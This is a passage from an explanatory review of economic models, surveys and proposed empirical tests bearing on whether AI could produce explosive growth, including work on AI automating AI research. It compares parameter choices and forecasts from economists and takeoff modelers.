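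It matters much sooner in the fast scenario, where machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Φ is then 2.06. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In slides from May titled *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls this case "Moore's Law Everywhere" and shows growth reaching 13%.

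These dates are already too early. The March simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, roughly double actual US growth. The dates in the fast scenario are better read as the number of years after machines start improving that quickly.

### What would have to change

As long as capital's share of income stays stable, income per person in the model grows at roughly

b + x × (1 − 1/ρ)

where b is people's own improvement (0.5% a year) and x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. The multiplier, 1 − 1/ρ, is the same as in the task model that Clancy relied on. Solving for x gives the speed of automation that fast growth would need:

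| Value of ρ | Where it comes from | Yearly automation for 20% growth | Yearly automation for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.3 | Jones and Tonetti, March | 12% of remaining tasks | 16% |
| −1 | Jones and Tonetti, January | 8% | 12% |
| −0.65 | GATE | 7% | 10% |

Automation has historically reduced people's share of tasks by 1.7% a year, and by about 4% a year in the computer industry. Growth of 20% would require automation four to seven times as fast as the historical pace. Replacing Jones and Tonetti's ρ with GATE's lowers the required speed by about two-fifths, but that alone would not make 20% growth possible at the historical pace. If automation reduced people's share of tasks by 12% a year, the share would halve every five and a half years instead of every 41, and would fall from 19% to about 5.5% in ten years.

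Machines would also have to improve quickly enough to make this automation profitable. With the March settings, 20% growth requires machines to get about 36% better at their tasks every year, compared with about 4% in the past and 10% in the computer industry. The figure is so high because the remaining tasks get steadily harder for machines, at a rate the authors fitted to the years since 1950. In their equations, new ideas improve machines at every task in the same proportion, so the hard tasks never become relatively easier. Many takeoff modelers expect AI that could learn almost any job, which would break that pattern.

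More productive research would also make growth speed up sooner. If AI raised the return to research from a third to a half, Φ in the historical scenario would rise from 0.95 to 1.43. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti modeled a one-time 25% increase in research productivity. After 20 years, output was 22% above its old trend instead of 4%, or about one extra percentage point of growth a year.

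### Why AI optimists were not persuaded

Coey, writing in March before the second draft, saw nothing particularly "AI" about the model, since a growth economist of ten years ago would have recognised all its parts. He thought it was a reasonable way to measure past automation but doubted that it would make optimists reconsider. The model's settings come from at least forty years of data, while optimists believe that the last three to five years have changed what anyone can infer from those data.

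Some of the changes Coey suggests would probably make less difference than he hopes. He expects inventors to concentrate on whatever tasks are holding growth back, but as Clancy had told Besiroglu, inventors have always had that incentive, and the historical pace already includes its effects. Coey would also add digital workers to the model. The model's machines can already fully replace people at any task they can do, so digital workers would matter only if they multiplied much faster than other machines or could do tasks that other machines can't.

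Coey's most useful suggestion is to model AI that helps people with a bottleneck task without taking it over. Jones and Tonetti rule this out, because in their model a computer never makes a person better at a human task. If AI made people 5% better each year at the tasks they keep, growth would rise by about 5 percentage points, even with no further automation. Coey adds that this may be closer to how people use AI for at least some tasks. He also wants a model that separates ideas about AI from other ideas, though he concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them.

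Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post prompted by one of Jones's talks, accepts the equations but disputes their inputs. The blogger expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, against 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, and attributes almost all of the difference to robots. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably keep doing some tasks for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or calming a confused dementia patient at night. The blogger expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires. After that, ρ would no longer make growth depend on human labour, and energy or some other input would become the weak link.

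This identifies the disagreement well, but the evidence for the date is weak. The main evidence is METR's finding that AI can complete increasingly long tasks. Those are mostly software tasks, and the blogger asserts without support that the trend carries over to physical work. Two papers on robot dexterity support the idea that better software can make up for clumsy hardware, but not the claim that robots will match ordinary workers within four years.

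### AI that improves AI

Greenblatt had objected that GATE leaves out AI doing research. Jones and Tonetti include it, but they assume research is automated only as fast as everything else. If AI speeds up AI research in particular, AI progress could far outpace progress in the rest of the economy.

Since his 2021 report, Davidson has worked on this question with economists. He wrote *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026) with Tom Houlden and the economists Korinek and Basil Halperin. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues built their own models on that paper, which they describe as a general theory of growth in which innovations in different fields feed one another and higher output feeds back into innovation. Their team also combines economists from Stanford, MIT and other universities with staff of METR,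 an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The team includes Halperin and Trammell, who works at both Stanford and Epoch AI.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. Better algorithms are the main thing that could still improve. They already save a great deal, since training a model to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, now takes about one seven-hundredth of the computing it took then. In the simplest model with AI researchers, progress accelerates by itself if

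u + v × w > 1

Suppose algorithms become 1% more efficient. This directly changes the amount of new improvement each year by u%, because earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder to find. It also makes AI w% more capable, and each 1% of extra capability adds v% to the yearly improvement. The total change in yearly improvement is therefore about (u + vw)%. The growth rate of efficiency rises only if u + vw is greater than 1, meaning that yearly improvement grows by a larger percentage than efficiency itself.

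In GATE's figures for software research, φ is 0.32, so u is 0.68. If AI did all the research, and software that was twice as efficient could run twice as many AI researchers, v × w would equal λ. At Epoch's initial λ of 0.4, u + v × w is 1.08 and progress accelerates. If AI's contribution were half as strong, the sum would be 0.88 and progress would slow down. AI's contribution would need to be at 80% of full strength to keep progress steady. At the final λ of 0.14, the sum is 0.82 even if AI does all the research.

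Automating all AI research therefore does not guarantee an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues make this point against the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. The sum can also fall as AI improves, because researchers may run short of data, human judgment about which ideas to try, or computing power for experiments.

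The team measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for AI models. They calculate that progress would sustain itself if each additional point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on the speed-ups that AI engineers report, they estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a 2.4-fold gain in research productivity, and 15% to a fourfold gain.

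They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but that it is getting stronger and could become self-sustaining soon. They call the calculation rough, and the 9% could easily be too high. An engineer who writes code twice as fast may not find improvements twice as fast, especially if experiments still take as long as before. AI companies could settle much of this by publishing how quickly their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending among people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

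Progress could also be very rapid with a loop below the threshold, because companies keep adding computing power. Cunningham and colleagues see a real possibility that the narrow ability to improve AI systems could advance rapidly without the broad abilities that most jobs need, so a loop above the threshold might do little for GDP.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), published the same month, takes a more alarmed view. It argues that AI is on track to do most AI research work within a few years, and that this could squeeze years of progress into months or less. That forecast does not contradict the 9%, which describes the recent past. One of the facts it leads with is that AI now writes most of the code at the companies that build it. But this is weak evidence about the threshold, which depends on how much extra progress the code brings.

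### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Korinek and Charles Jones are usually at opposite ends of the range of forecasts, but in September 2026 they and three co-authors published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* through an institute at the AI company Anthropic. The paper models the American economy to 2030 under three scenarios and assigns them no probabilities. GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI if change is modest, 8.3% higher if it is substantial, and 32% higher if it is extreme.

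All three scenarios set ρ, which describes how well tasks substitute for one another, to −1. Their results differ because they make different assumptions about how many tasks AI can affect, how widely people use it, how much each use saves, and whether AI replaces workers or helps them. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP growth reaches 15% a year, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

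Growth of 15% falls short of every definition of explosive growth in this debate, but the model leaves out most of what could push growth higher. It includes no advances in robotics, which is largely why the authors stop at 2030. AI-assisted research adds less than 1% to labour productivity in every scenario, because physical tasks still hold research back and the model omits important feedback between research and automation. The authors say the model therefore cannot produce the explosive growth in the paper by Davidson and his co-authors, and that its estimates of the effects of AI-assisted research are probably a lower bound.

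The team also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do and how people will use it. When the median answers are put into the model, the result is close to the substantial scenario. The authors say this scenario corresponds to several published forecasts, including those of Aghion and Bunel and of the Penn Wharton Budget Model. The match is loose, since those two forecasts were 0.68 and 0.15 percentage points a year, while the scenario's 8.3% gain by 2030 requires well over one point a year.

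### Coefficient Giving's calculator

Coefficient Giving, which published Davidson's report when it was called Open Philanthropy, has a new model of what a boom in rich countries would mean for poor ones. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, assumes that growth in the leading economies climbs from 2% to 18% a year over 15 years. In the model, AI research and software change within a few years, while power stations, factories and regulation take roughly another decade. Poor countries get the same boost ten years later. By year 25, their incomes are about a fifth of what they would have been without the delay.

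The 18% comes from Korinek and Suh's scenario of full automation, in which

growth = i × q − d

Here i is the share of output that the economy invests, q is the yearly output from each dollar of machines, and d is the share of machines that wears out each year. Korinek and Suh's values of 56%, 0.5 and 10% give 18% growth. The figures Jones and Tonetti use for the present economy (20%, 0.4 and 5%) give 3%. Capable robots would therefore not be enough for the 30% growth that the blogger Bayesian Investor expects. At today's rate of investment, each dollar of machines would have to produce $1.75 a year, more than four times as much as now.

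Latham-Proença lets users choose how much of the remaining human work machines will take over, and does not claim to know the answer. If machines take over half of it, growth reaches 7.7%, and at three-quarters it reaches 12.1%. If people keep just 5%, the formula gives about 16.7%. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% if people keep any fixed share of tasks for good.

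Part of this enormous difference comes from ρ, which is zero in the calculator, so that enough machine output can make up for any shortage of human work. Part comes from the time horizon. The calculator covers 25 years and holds growth at its final rate, although in the task equation behind it growth would slowly fade as well. The three models differ on both points:

| Model | ρ | Mild case | Extreme case | What separates the cases |
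|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, March | −2.3 | 2.5% growth in 2075 | Infinite income before 2060 | Machines improve 3.6 or 9.5 points a year faster than people |
| Korinek and colleagues | −1 | GDP 1.6% higher in 2030 | GDP 32% higher, growth of 15% | How much cognitive work AI does, and how much it saves |
| Latham-Proença | 0 | 7.7% growth after 15 years | 18% growth after 15 years | Machines take over half or all of the remaining human work |

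Each model keeps ρ fixed and moves from mild to extreme results by changing what AI can do or how quickly it improves. The choice of ρ still matters when comparing models, and the values range from −2.3 to 0, with little direct evidence for any of them.

### What each side has taken from the other

Jones and Tonetti thank Trammell and the participants in a METR seminar in their March draft, but not in the January one. They also added the fast scenario in March, but do not say that Trammell or the seminar prompted it. They cite Davidson's report, Erdil and Besiroglu's review, and GATE for the possibility of explosive growth, and present their own contribution as measuring what the earlier papers had treated only in theory.

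Cunningham and colleagues trace the economics of self-improving AI to both the task model of Aghion, Jones and Jones and a model of AI takeoff that Davidson published in 2023. Korinek and colleagues compare their extreme scenario with Davidson's model and with GATE, and they thank Acemoglu, Benjamin Jones, Tonetti and Cunningham for comments.

The clearest example of borrowing in the other direction is at Coefficient Giving. Latham-Proença takes the task model from growth economists and the central growth rate from Korinek and Suh, and cites METR's measurements to support a short first phase. In 2021 the organisation was asking whether growth could exceed 30%. In the central case of its calculator, which assumes that machines eventually do everything, growth now stops rising at 18%, although Latham-Proença notes that strong enough feedback from automated research could keep the rate rising.

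## Forecast surveys, joint seminars and the tests proposed

Much of the difference between the models' results comes from inputs their builders chose. Karger and colleagues instead asked several groups of people to forecast the same quantities, given the same descriptions of what AI could do. The team included Trammell and Halperin, who have both worked on theories of explosive growth.

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The questions took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour. Only two of the 69 economists were on the researchers' list of Nobel laureates and other well-known economists, and the economists who took part were younger and more European than those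 invited. Karger and colleagues weighted the economists' answers to correct for experience and location, which made little difference.

### Three descriptions of AI in 2030

Respondents judged which of three scenarios would best match AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person five days, robots wash dishes as quickly as people, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.

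In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and customer service agent, finishes years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do now. The researchers told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation, social norms or technical difficulties might delay its use.

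On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The table shows each group's median forecast of yearly growth in US GDP, with company employees and policy researchers combined as AI experts:

| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress | Growth, 2025–29 | If progress is rapid | Growth, 2045–49 | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
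| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 62% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 59% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

No group's median forecast came near explosive growth, even in the rapid-progress scenario. In their abstract, Karger and colleagues put experts' growth forecast for that scenario at around 4%, but the economists' median never exceeds 3.5%.

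An extra percentage point still matters. The economists forecast that GDP in 2050 would be $54.7 trillion under rapid progress, a quarter more than the $43.7 trillion they expected overall, and that TFP would be growing by 2.5% a year instead of 1.5%. That difference in TFP growth is about 14 times Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect. Even the economists' overall forecast of 2.5% growth for 2025–29 is higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts the researchers compared it with, which were all close to 2%.

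The economists were also very unsure. For 2045–49 under rapid progress, the median economist saw a 10% chance of growth below 1% a year and a 10% chance of growth above 7%. For the median AI expert, the corresponding growth rates were 2.3% and 9.3%. A few respondents expected much higher growth. Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10% when they combined each group's probabilities. The AI experts' combined forecast gave at least a 10% chance of growth that high under rapid progress, but because of the cap, it doesn't show how much of that chance was for growth of 20% or 30%.

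### Why economists expected so little from rapid AI

Slow adoption was the economists' most common explanation. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers each took decades to affect productivity. The researchers estimated that people used generative AI in about 3% of working hours in 2024. The median economist expected this share to reach 10% by 2030, and only 24% if AI progressed rapidly.

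That is a good reason to expect little extra growth by 2030, but a weaker one for the later period. In the rapid scenario, economists expected AI to assist with 62% of working hours by 2050, almost twenty years after it had surpassed people at most tasks. They still forecast growth of only 3.5%. Some other obstacle must therefore account for much of their caution.

Some economists expected an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change to cancel out part of the gain from AI. Others doubted that companies could build power stations, data centres and robot factories quickly enough, or noted that people would still be a bottleneck in some sectors. Karger and colleagues also report that several economists pointed out in their written answers that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth.

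Some effects of rapid progress might even hold GDP down, such as war, unrest or large numbers of people leaving work. In that scenario, the median economist expected 55% of American adults to be working or looking for work by 2050, down from 62.6% in 2025. The researchers attribute about 10 million of the lost jobs to AI. With fewer people working, GDP growth understates the change in labour productivity, which economists expected to grow by 4% a year, about twice the present rate.

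The fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh all these obstacles. Some thought American GDP might stop being a useful measure, because nobody knows whether statisticians would count an economy in outer space, or whether the United States would still exist.

Some economists may not have fully accepted the rapid scenario. Respondents who departed from its wording mostly assumed that AI would master cognitive work faster than robots mastered physical work. The survey pages also displayed historical growth rates prominently, which may have pulled forecasts towards those rates. And AI that surpasses people at *most* tasks still leaves some for people to do, a distinction that was central to the debate between Clancy and Besiroglu. So 3.5% is what economists expect after a very large advance in AI, not their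 forecast for full automation.

### Disagreement about AI or about its effects

Cunningham had concluded from the published forecasts that people disagree mainly about how quickly AI will improve, and much less about the economics. Karger and colleagues checked this by dividing the variation in the economists' GDP forecasts for 2030 into four parts:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth, for a given level of AI | 78.7% |
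| Differences between economists about growth, for a given level of AI | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about how far AI will advance | 4.9% |
| Differences between economists about how far AI will advance | 0.3% |

Most of the variation is plain uncertainty. Only the second and fourth rows measure disagreement between people, and about 98% of that disagreement concerns the effects of AI. The result for 2050 is almost the same.

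Two other findings support it. Economists who thought rapid progress was more likely than their colleagues did forecast only slightly higher growth. Another panel of experts, surveyed in February 2026, gave rapid progress a higher probability but made nearly the same economic forecasts.

But the calculation does not show that Cunningham was wrong about the whole debate. The economists expected rapid AI progress to add only about one percentage point to growth, so disagreeing about its probability could not change their forecasts much. A quarter of them gave it a probability below about 7%, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Moving from 7% to 20% raises expected growth by 0.13 points if rapid AI progress adds one point, but by more than 3.5 points if it means 30% growth.

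People who share the takeoff modelers' view of the economics have good reason to argue about when the AI will arrive, but for most economists in the survey the date makes little difference. Karger and colleagues studied disagreement among economists, while Cunningham compared forecasts, including those from GATE and from Korinek and Suh's scenario. The survey shows that accepting a very optimistic description of AI is not enough to make economists, or even most AI experts, forecast explosive growth.

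Some of the 16.1% may in fact reflect disagreement about AI, because two economists who both imagined rapid progress may have had quite different robots in mind. The researchers acknowledge this but doubt that it explains much of the result. They also excluded between 11% and 21% of the economists' answers, depending on the question, because the probabilities were inconsistent with one another.

### The Clark Center's poll

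In late 2025 the Clark Center, which polls panels of leading American and European economists, asked whether AI would substantially increase the growth of income per person in the United States and Western Europe over the next ten years. With answers weighted by the respondents' confidence, 46% of the American panel agreed, 47% were uncertain and 8% disagreed. On the European panel, 44% agreed, 50% were uncertain and 6% disagreed.

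Acemoglu was one of the few who disagreed. He wrote that the applications needed for large gains do not exist yet, and that complex organisations would take time to adopt them. Chad Syverson of Chicago Booth expected substantial gains, though he thought the statistics would probably understate them at first and overstate them later.

The poll seems more optimistic than the survey, but it did not define "substantial". Olivier Blanchard, who agreed with the statement, thought it more likely than not that AI would add at least 0.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth. The median economist in the survey expected GDP growth about half a percentage point above most official forecasts. An economist could therefore consistently agree with the Clark Center's statement and forecast 2.5% growth in the survey by Karger and colleagues.

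### Talks at Stanford

Polls cannot show how economists would answer a takeoff modeler's arguments. On 27 October 2025 Besiroglu, by then the head of Mechanize, made his case at Stanford. According to the abstract in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future* (2025), he planned to explain why economists expect growth of about 2% a year while many leading AI researchers predict Dyson spheres, structures that would capture most of a star's energy. He also planned to discuss what evidence might change economists' minds.

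Stanford's page names only Besiroglu. *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future*, an account on Alma Mater, a student-run site about academic events, describes him in conversation with Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the lab. The account garbles at least one name and omits Brynjolfsson's replies, so it records Besiroglu's case better than the exchange.

In that account, Besiroglu gave three reasons for economists' scepticism. They trust the steady growth since the Second World War more than the longer record, they prefer simple models based on what they can observe, and they usually study what happens when existing technology gets cheaper rather than what a new kind of technology might do. He also argued that with software as efficient as the brain, which nobody has written, an AI worker running on a $50,000 chip with roughly the brain's computing power could earn back the chip's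 price within a year, and productive capacity could double every year.

The proposed evidence is less clear. One suggestion was a long run of growth below 2% despite major advances in AI, which would support the economists and should worry Besiroglu. Another was AI that could do complex office work in realistic simulations at falling cost. But the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey had already considered more capable AI than that, and it raised their growth forecasts for 2025–29 by less than a percentage point.

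Besiroglu's third suggestion, large and transparent field trials, is more promising. If firms handed whole jobs to AI and produced much more at lower cost, that would be evidence against the economists' belief that adoption will be slow. Small gains in real firms after large gains in simulations would support the sceptics.

A month earlier, on 18 and 19 September 2025, the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER, 2025) hosted a workshop at Stanford on the economics of transformative AI, organised by Ajay Agrawal, Korinek and Brynjolfsson. Each paper got 20 minutes, followed by ten minutes from a discussant and 20 minutes of questions. The workshop took up a premise that Besiroglu had complained economists refuse to consider, that machines could think as well as people or better. NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI* collects sixteen studies on what would happen if they could.

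Restrepo's (2025) workshop paper, *We Won't be Missed*, addresses weak links by distinguishing bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which is not. As computing power expands in his model, machines take over all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work. Output then grows because computing power grows, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. A task that only people can do would therefore limit growth only if it were a bottleneck. For example, people might always prefer human musicians without that preference slowing growth in the rest of the economy.

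In *Discussion*, a comment on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) praise him for defining AGI in economic terms. His conclusions are close to takeoff modelers' claims, but he assumes that machines can do every bottleneck task, which economists such as Benjamin Jones doubt.

### Trammell's signs of a singularity

The longest discussion of evidence took place on Epoch AI's podcast, where Anson Ho, one of GATE's builders, interviewed Trammell. Trammell said that growth about ten times the present rate is more likely than not within fifty years, and he gave roughly even odds to growth much faster than that.

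Ho asked Trammell how anyone could detect an economic singularity. Trammell started with Nordhaus's tests, and considered capital's share of income the most reliable. If robots and computers can do everything people do, and their numbers keep growing, their owners must receive an ever larger share of income. Trammell had updated Nordhaus's figures and added a few similar ones, and found them all as flat as before.

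A flat capital share favours the sceptics for now. But Trammell compared the test to forecasting the weather by looking out of the window, since the share may not rise until a singularity is already under way. A small rise would be weak evidence for the takeoff modelers, because the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected labour's share to fall from 55% to 50% by 2050 even with ordinary growth, and to 45% under rapid progress. Only a faster or larger fall in labour's share would clearly favour the modelers.

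Trammell's own addition looks at particular products and might give an earlier warning. Suppose a café sells a coffee for $5. It pays $1 to its staff, keeps $1 for its owners, and spends $3 on beans, cups and electricity. The $3 is not all income for capital, because the bean supplier also has workers, as does the company that made its tractor. Trammell follows every dollar back through the suppliers until all of it has gone to workers or owners. (He leaves taxes out of the example.) The owners' total is the "network-adjusted capital share":

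k = c + a₁k₁ + a₂k₂ + …

Here k is the share for the coffee, c is the part of the price that the café's owners keep, a₁ is the part spent on the first input, and k₁ is the share for that input. If half of the $3 eventually goes to owners, the share for the coffee is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 50%. Each industry has its own equation, and Trammell can solve the equations together because official statistics show what each industry buys from the others.

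If a product's share reached 100%, people would no longer do paid work at any stage of making it. Trammell is most interested in computer chips, because fully automated chip production could drive the automation of everything else. The share for chips has stayed at about half. A steady rise would be evidence for the takeoff modelers' view, perhaps years before any effect on GDP.

The measure has weaknesses. The detailed figures for chips come out only every five years, so they are often out of date. Profits also count as capital income, so a chip shortage could raise capital's share without any automation. And if AI first improves mainly through better software, as Greenblatt and others think possible, data on chip factories might not reflect it.

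Trammell would also like to measure the speed of automation directly. He criticised GATE for assuming an amount of computing at which AI can do everything, then filling in the path to that point, and Ho agreed that the path was "pretty made up". Once AI has completely taken over some tasks or occupations, researchers could instead measure what share of the remaining work it takes over each time models double in size. The takeoff modelers' case would be stronger if the result implies that AI will automate about a tenth of the remaining human tasks every year, which is roughly the pace Jones and Tonetti's equation requires for explosive growth. A result matching the historical pace of less than 2% a year would favour the sceptics.

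### Shenk's three questions

Anton Shenk, who wrote the AI Frontiers commentary, proposed tests that use data governments already collect. He traces the gap between forecasts to three questions:

| Question | Would favour explosive growth | Would favour the sceptics | Shenk's reading, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which jobs can AI do? | Wage gaps narrow across occupations, faster than retraining explains | Copywriters' wages fall, while nurses, teachers and tradespeople keep theirs | Gaps are not narrowing |
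| Can the economy absorb AI? | Adoption speeds up in regulated fields such as health care | Adoption stalls where licensing and liability rules apply | Below 10% in most sectors |
| Can AI automate research? | Discoveries grow with spending on computing | Discoveries still depend on the number of researchers | No upturn in scientific productivity |

He concludes that the sceptics are "winning on points", but only for now.

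The wage test is the weakest because both sides could expect the same result at first. A takeoff modeler would also expect AI to replace copywriters before nurses. Wage gaps could also narrow for other reasons, such as AI helping beginners more than experienced workers, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in customer service. The early evidence fits neither prediction well. According to a study cited by Karger and colleagues, employment in the sectors most exposed to AI has grown more slowly than elsewhere since late 2022, but wages there have not fallen.

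Adoption is a better test of the economists' main argument, as long as surveys measure how much firms use AI as well as whether they use it. An example from the Clark Center shows how far the answers can differ. In late 2025, The Economist estimated from Census Bureau data that 11% of Americans worked with AI, down slightly, while 88% of organisations in a McKinsey survey used it in at least one part of their business. Only about a third of those organisations had begun to expand their AI programmes beyond trials. Rapid adoption in hospitals would be strong evidence against the sceptics, but it would not show how much growth followed.

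Shenk's question about research matters most for explosive growth because it bears directly on the loop between AI and ideas. He suggests measuring patents per dollar of research spending, the time from a project's start to its first patent, and the success rate of clinical trials. Patent counts could mislead, because AI can make applications easier to write without improving the inventions. Success rates in clinical trials are harder to inflate, but trials take years. An answer might come sooner, at least for AI research, if AI companies published how fast their algorithms improve for a given number of researchers, as Cunningham and colleagues have asked them to do.

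### The economic record

American growth had not taken off by the end of 2025. Karger and colleagues used these figures as the starting point for their survey, and they show how far the economy would have to move:

| Measure | Recent figure | Economists' forecast for 2025–29 | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.39% a year | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| TFP growth | 0.97% a year | 1.2% | 2.0% |
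| Labour productivity growth | 1.94% a year | 2.0% | 3.2% |

These are five-year averages, so they change slowly. If GDP growth jumped from 2.4% to 7.4% in one year, the average would rise by one percentage point. Yearly figures would show an acceleration sooner, but they also move with recessions and recoveries.

Investment has changed much more. Karger and colleagues cite an Epoch estimate that five large technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) invested $448 billion in 2025. This equals about 1.5% of American GDP, although the companies did not spend all of it on AI or in the United States. The Clark Center puts the largest technology companies' planned spending on AI infrastructure at around $5 trillion by 2030. Both investment and business adoption have kept rising in 2026, so the 2025 figures understate current levels.

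### What slow growth and heavy spending can show

Slow growth so far fits the sceptics' forecasts, but it does not refute the claim that full automation would make growth explosive. That claim applies only once machines can do nearly all work, which they cannot do yet. Erdil and Besiroglu's example of steady automation allows for decades of ordinary growth first, as does Jones and Tonetti's model.

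The delay could be even longer than these models imply. Trammell gave Epoch AI an example he had heard from Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI. She had to write him an email about task-based models and then discuss them with him on a video call. AI might have written the email faster, but she would then have needed time to learn its wording before the call, so it was quicker to write the email herself. AI would have saved her no time unless it could also handle the call, in which case it would have replaced all of her work. If many jobs are like this, automation will have little effect for a long time and then a large effect quite suddenly.

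Trammell also thinks GDP might not register an explosion. The Baumol effect could persist even if machines made everything. New products start with a small share of spending because they are expensive, and old ones like food end with a small share because they are plentiful, so products in between dominate GDP. If machines made each product in turn almost free, spending would keep shifting to newer products that were still scarce, and measured growth could stay moderate even after full automation. He doubts this could keep growth at today's rate indefinitely, but thinks it could for a while.

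These arguments make the takeoff modelers' claim hard to disprove, which is a fair reason to be wary of it. But their equations also give predictions for partial automation. If plentiful machines went from doing 30% of all tasks to doing 35% in a year, and everyone they displaced found other work, output should rise by about 20% with GATE's value of ρ, and by about 8% even if tasks could not substitute for one another at all. If automation reached that speed and unemployment stayed low, but GDP grew by only 2.5%, that would be strong evidence against the equations long before full automation. If growth rose as predicted, economists would have to give up the idea that fast automation leaves growth unchanged.

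Nobody can run this test properly yet, because no official statistic records the share of tasks that machines do. Jones and Tonetti had to get their estimates from ChatGPT. Measuring that share regularly would do more to settle the dispute than another set of growth forecasts.

Heavy investment is equally weak evidence for explosive growth, because modest gains could justify it. American GDP is about $30 trillion, so Aghion and Bunel's ten-year gain of 6.8% would be worth around $2 trillion a year, more than four times what the five companies invested in 2025. Acemoglu's 0.66% would be worth only about $200 billion a year. Investors who spend this much probably expect larger gains than Acemoglu does, but they need not expect anything like explosive growth. The planned $5 trillion is also far less than GATE's planner would spend in a single year.

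Investors can also be wrong. Trammell suggested that AI companies keep spending partly because customers switch quickly to whichever model is best, so each company has to pay for a new model or lose its market. This competition can produce enormous investment even if the total benefit to the economy is small. Building data centres also adds to GDP during construction, whether or not anyone later uses them productively. A lasting rise in TFP would be better evidence, since spending alone cannot produce one.
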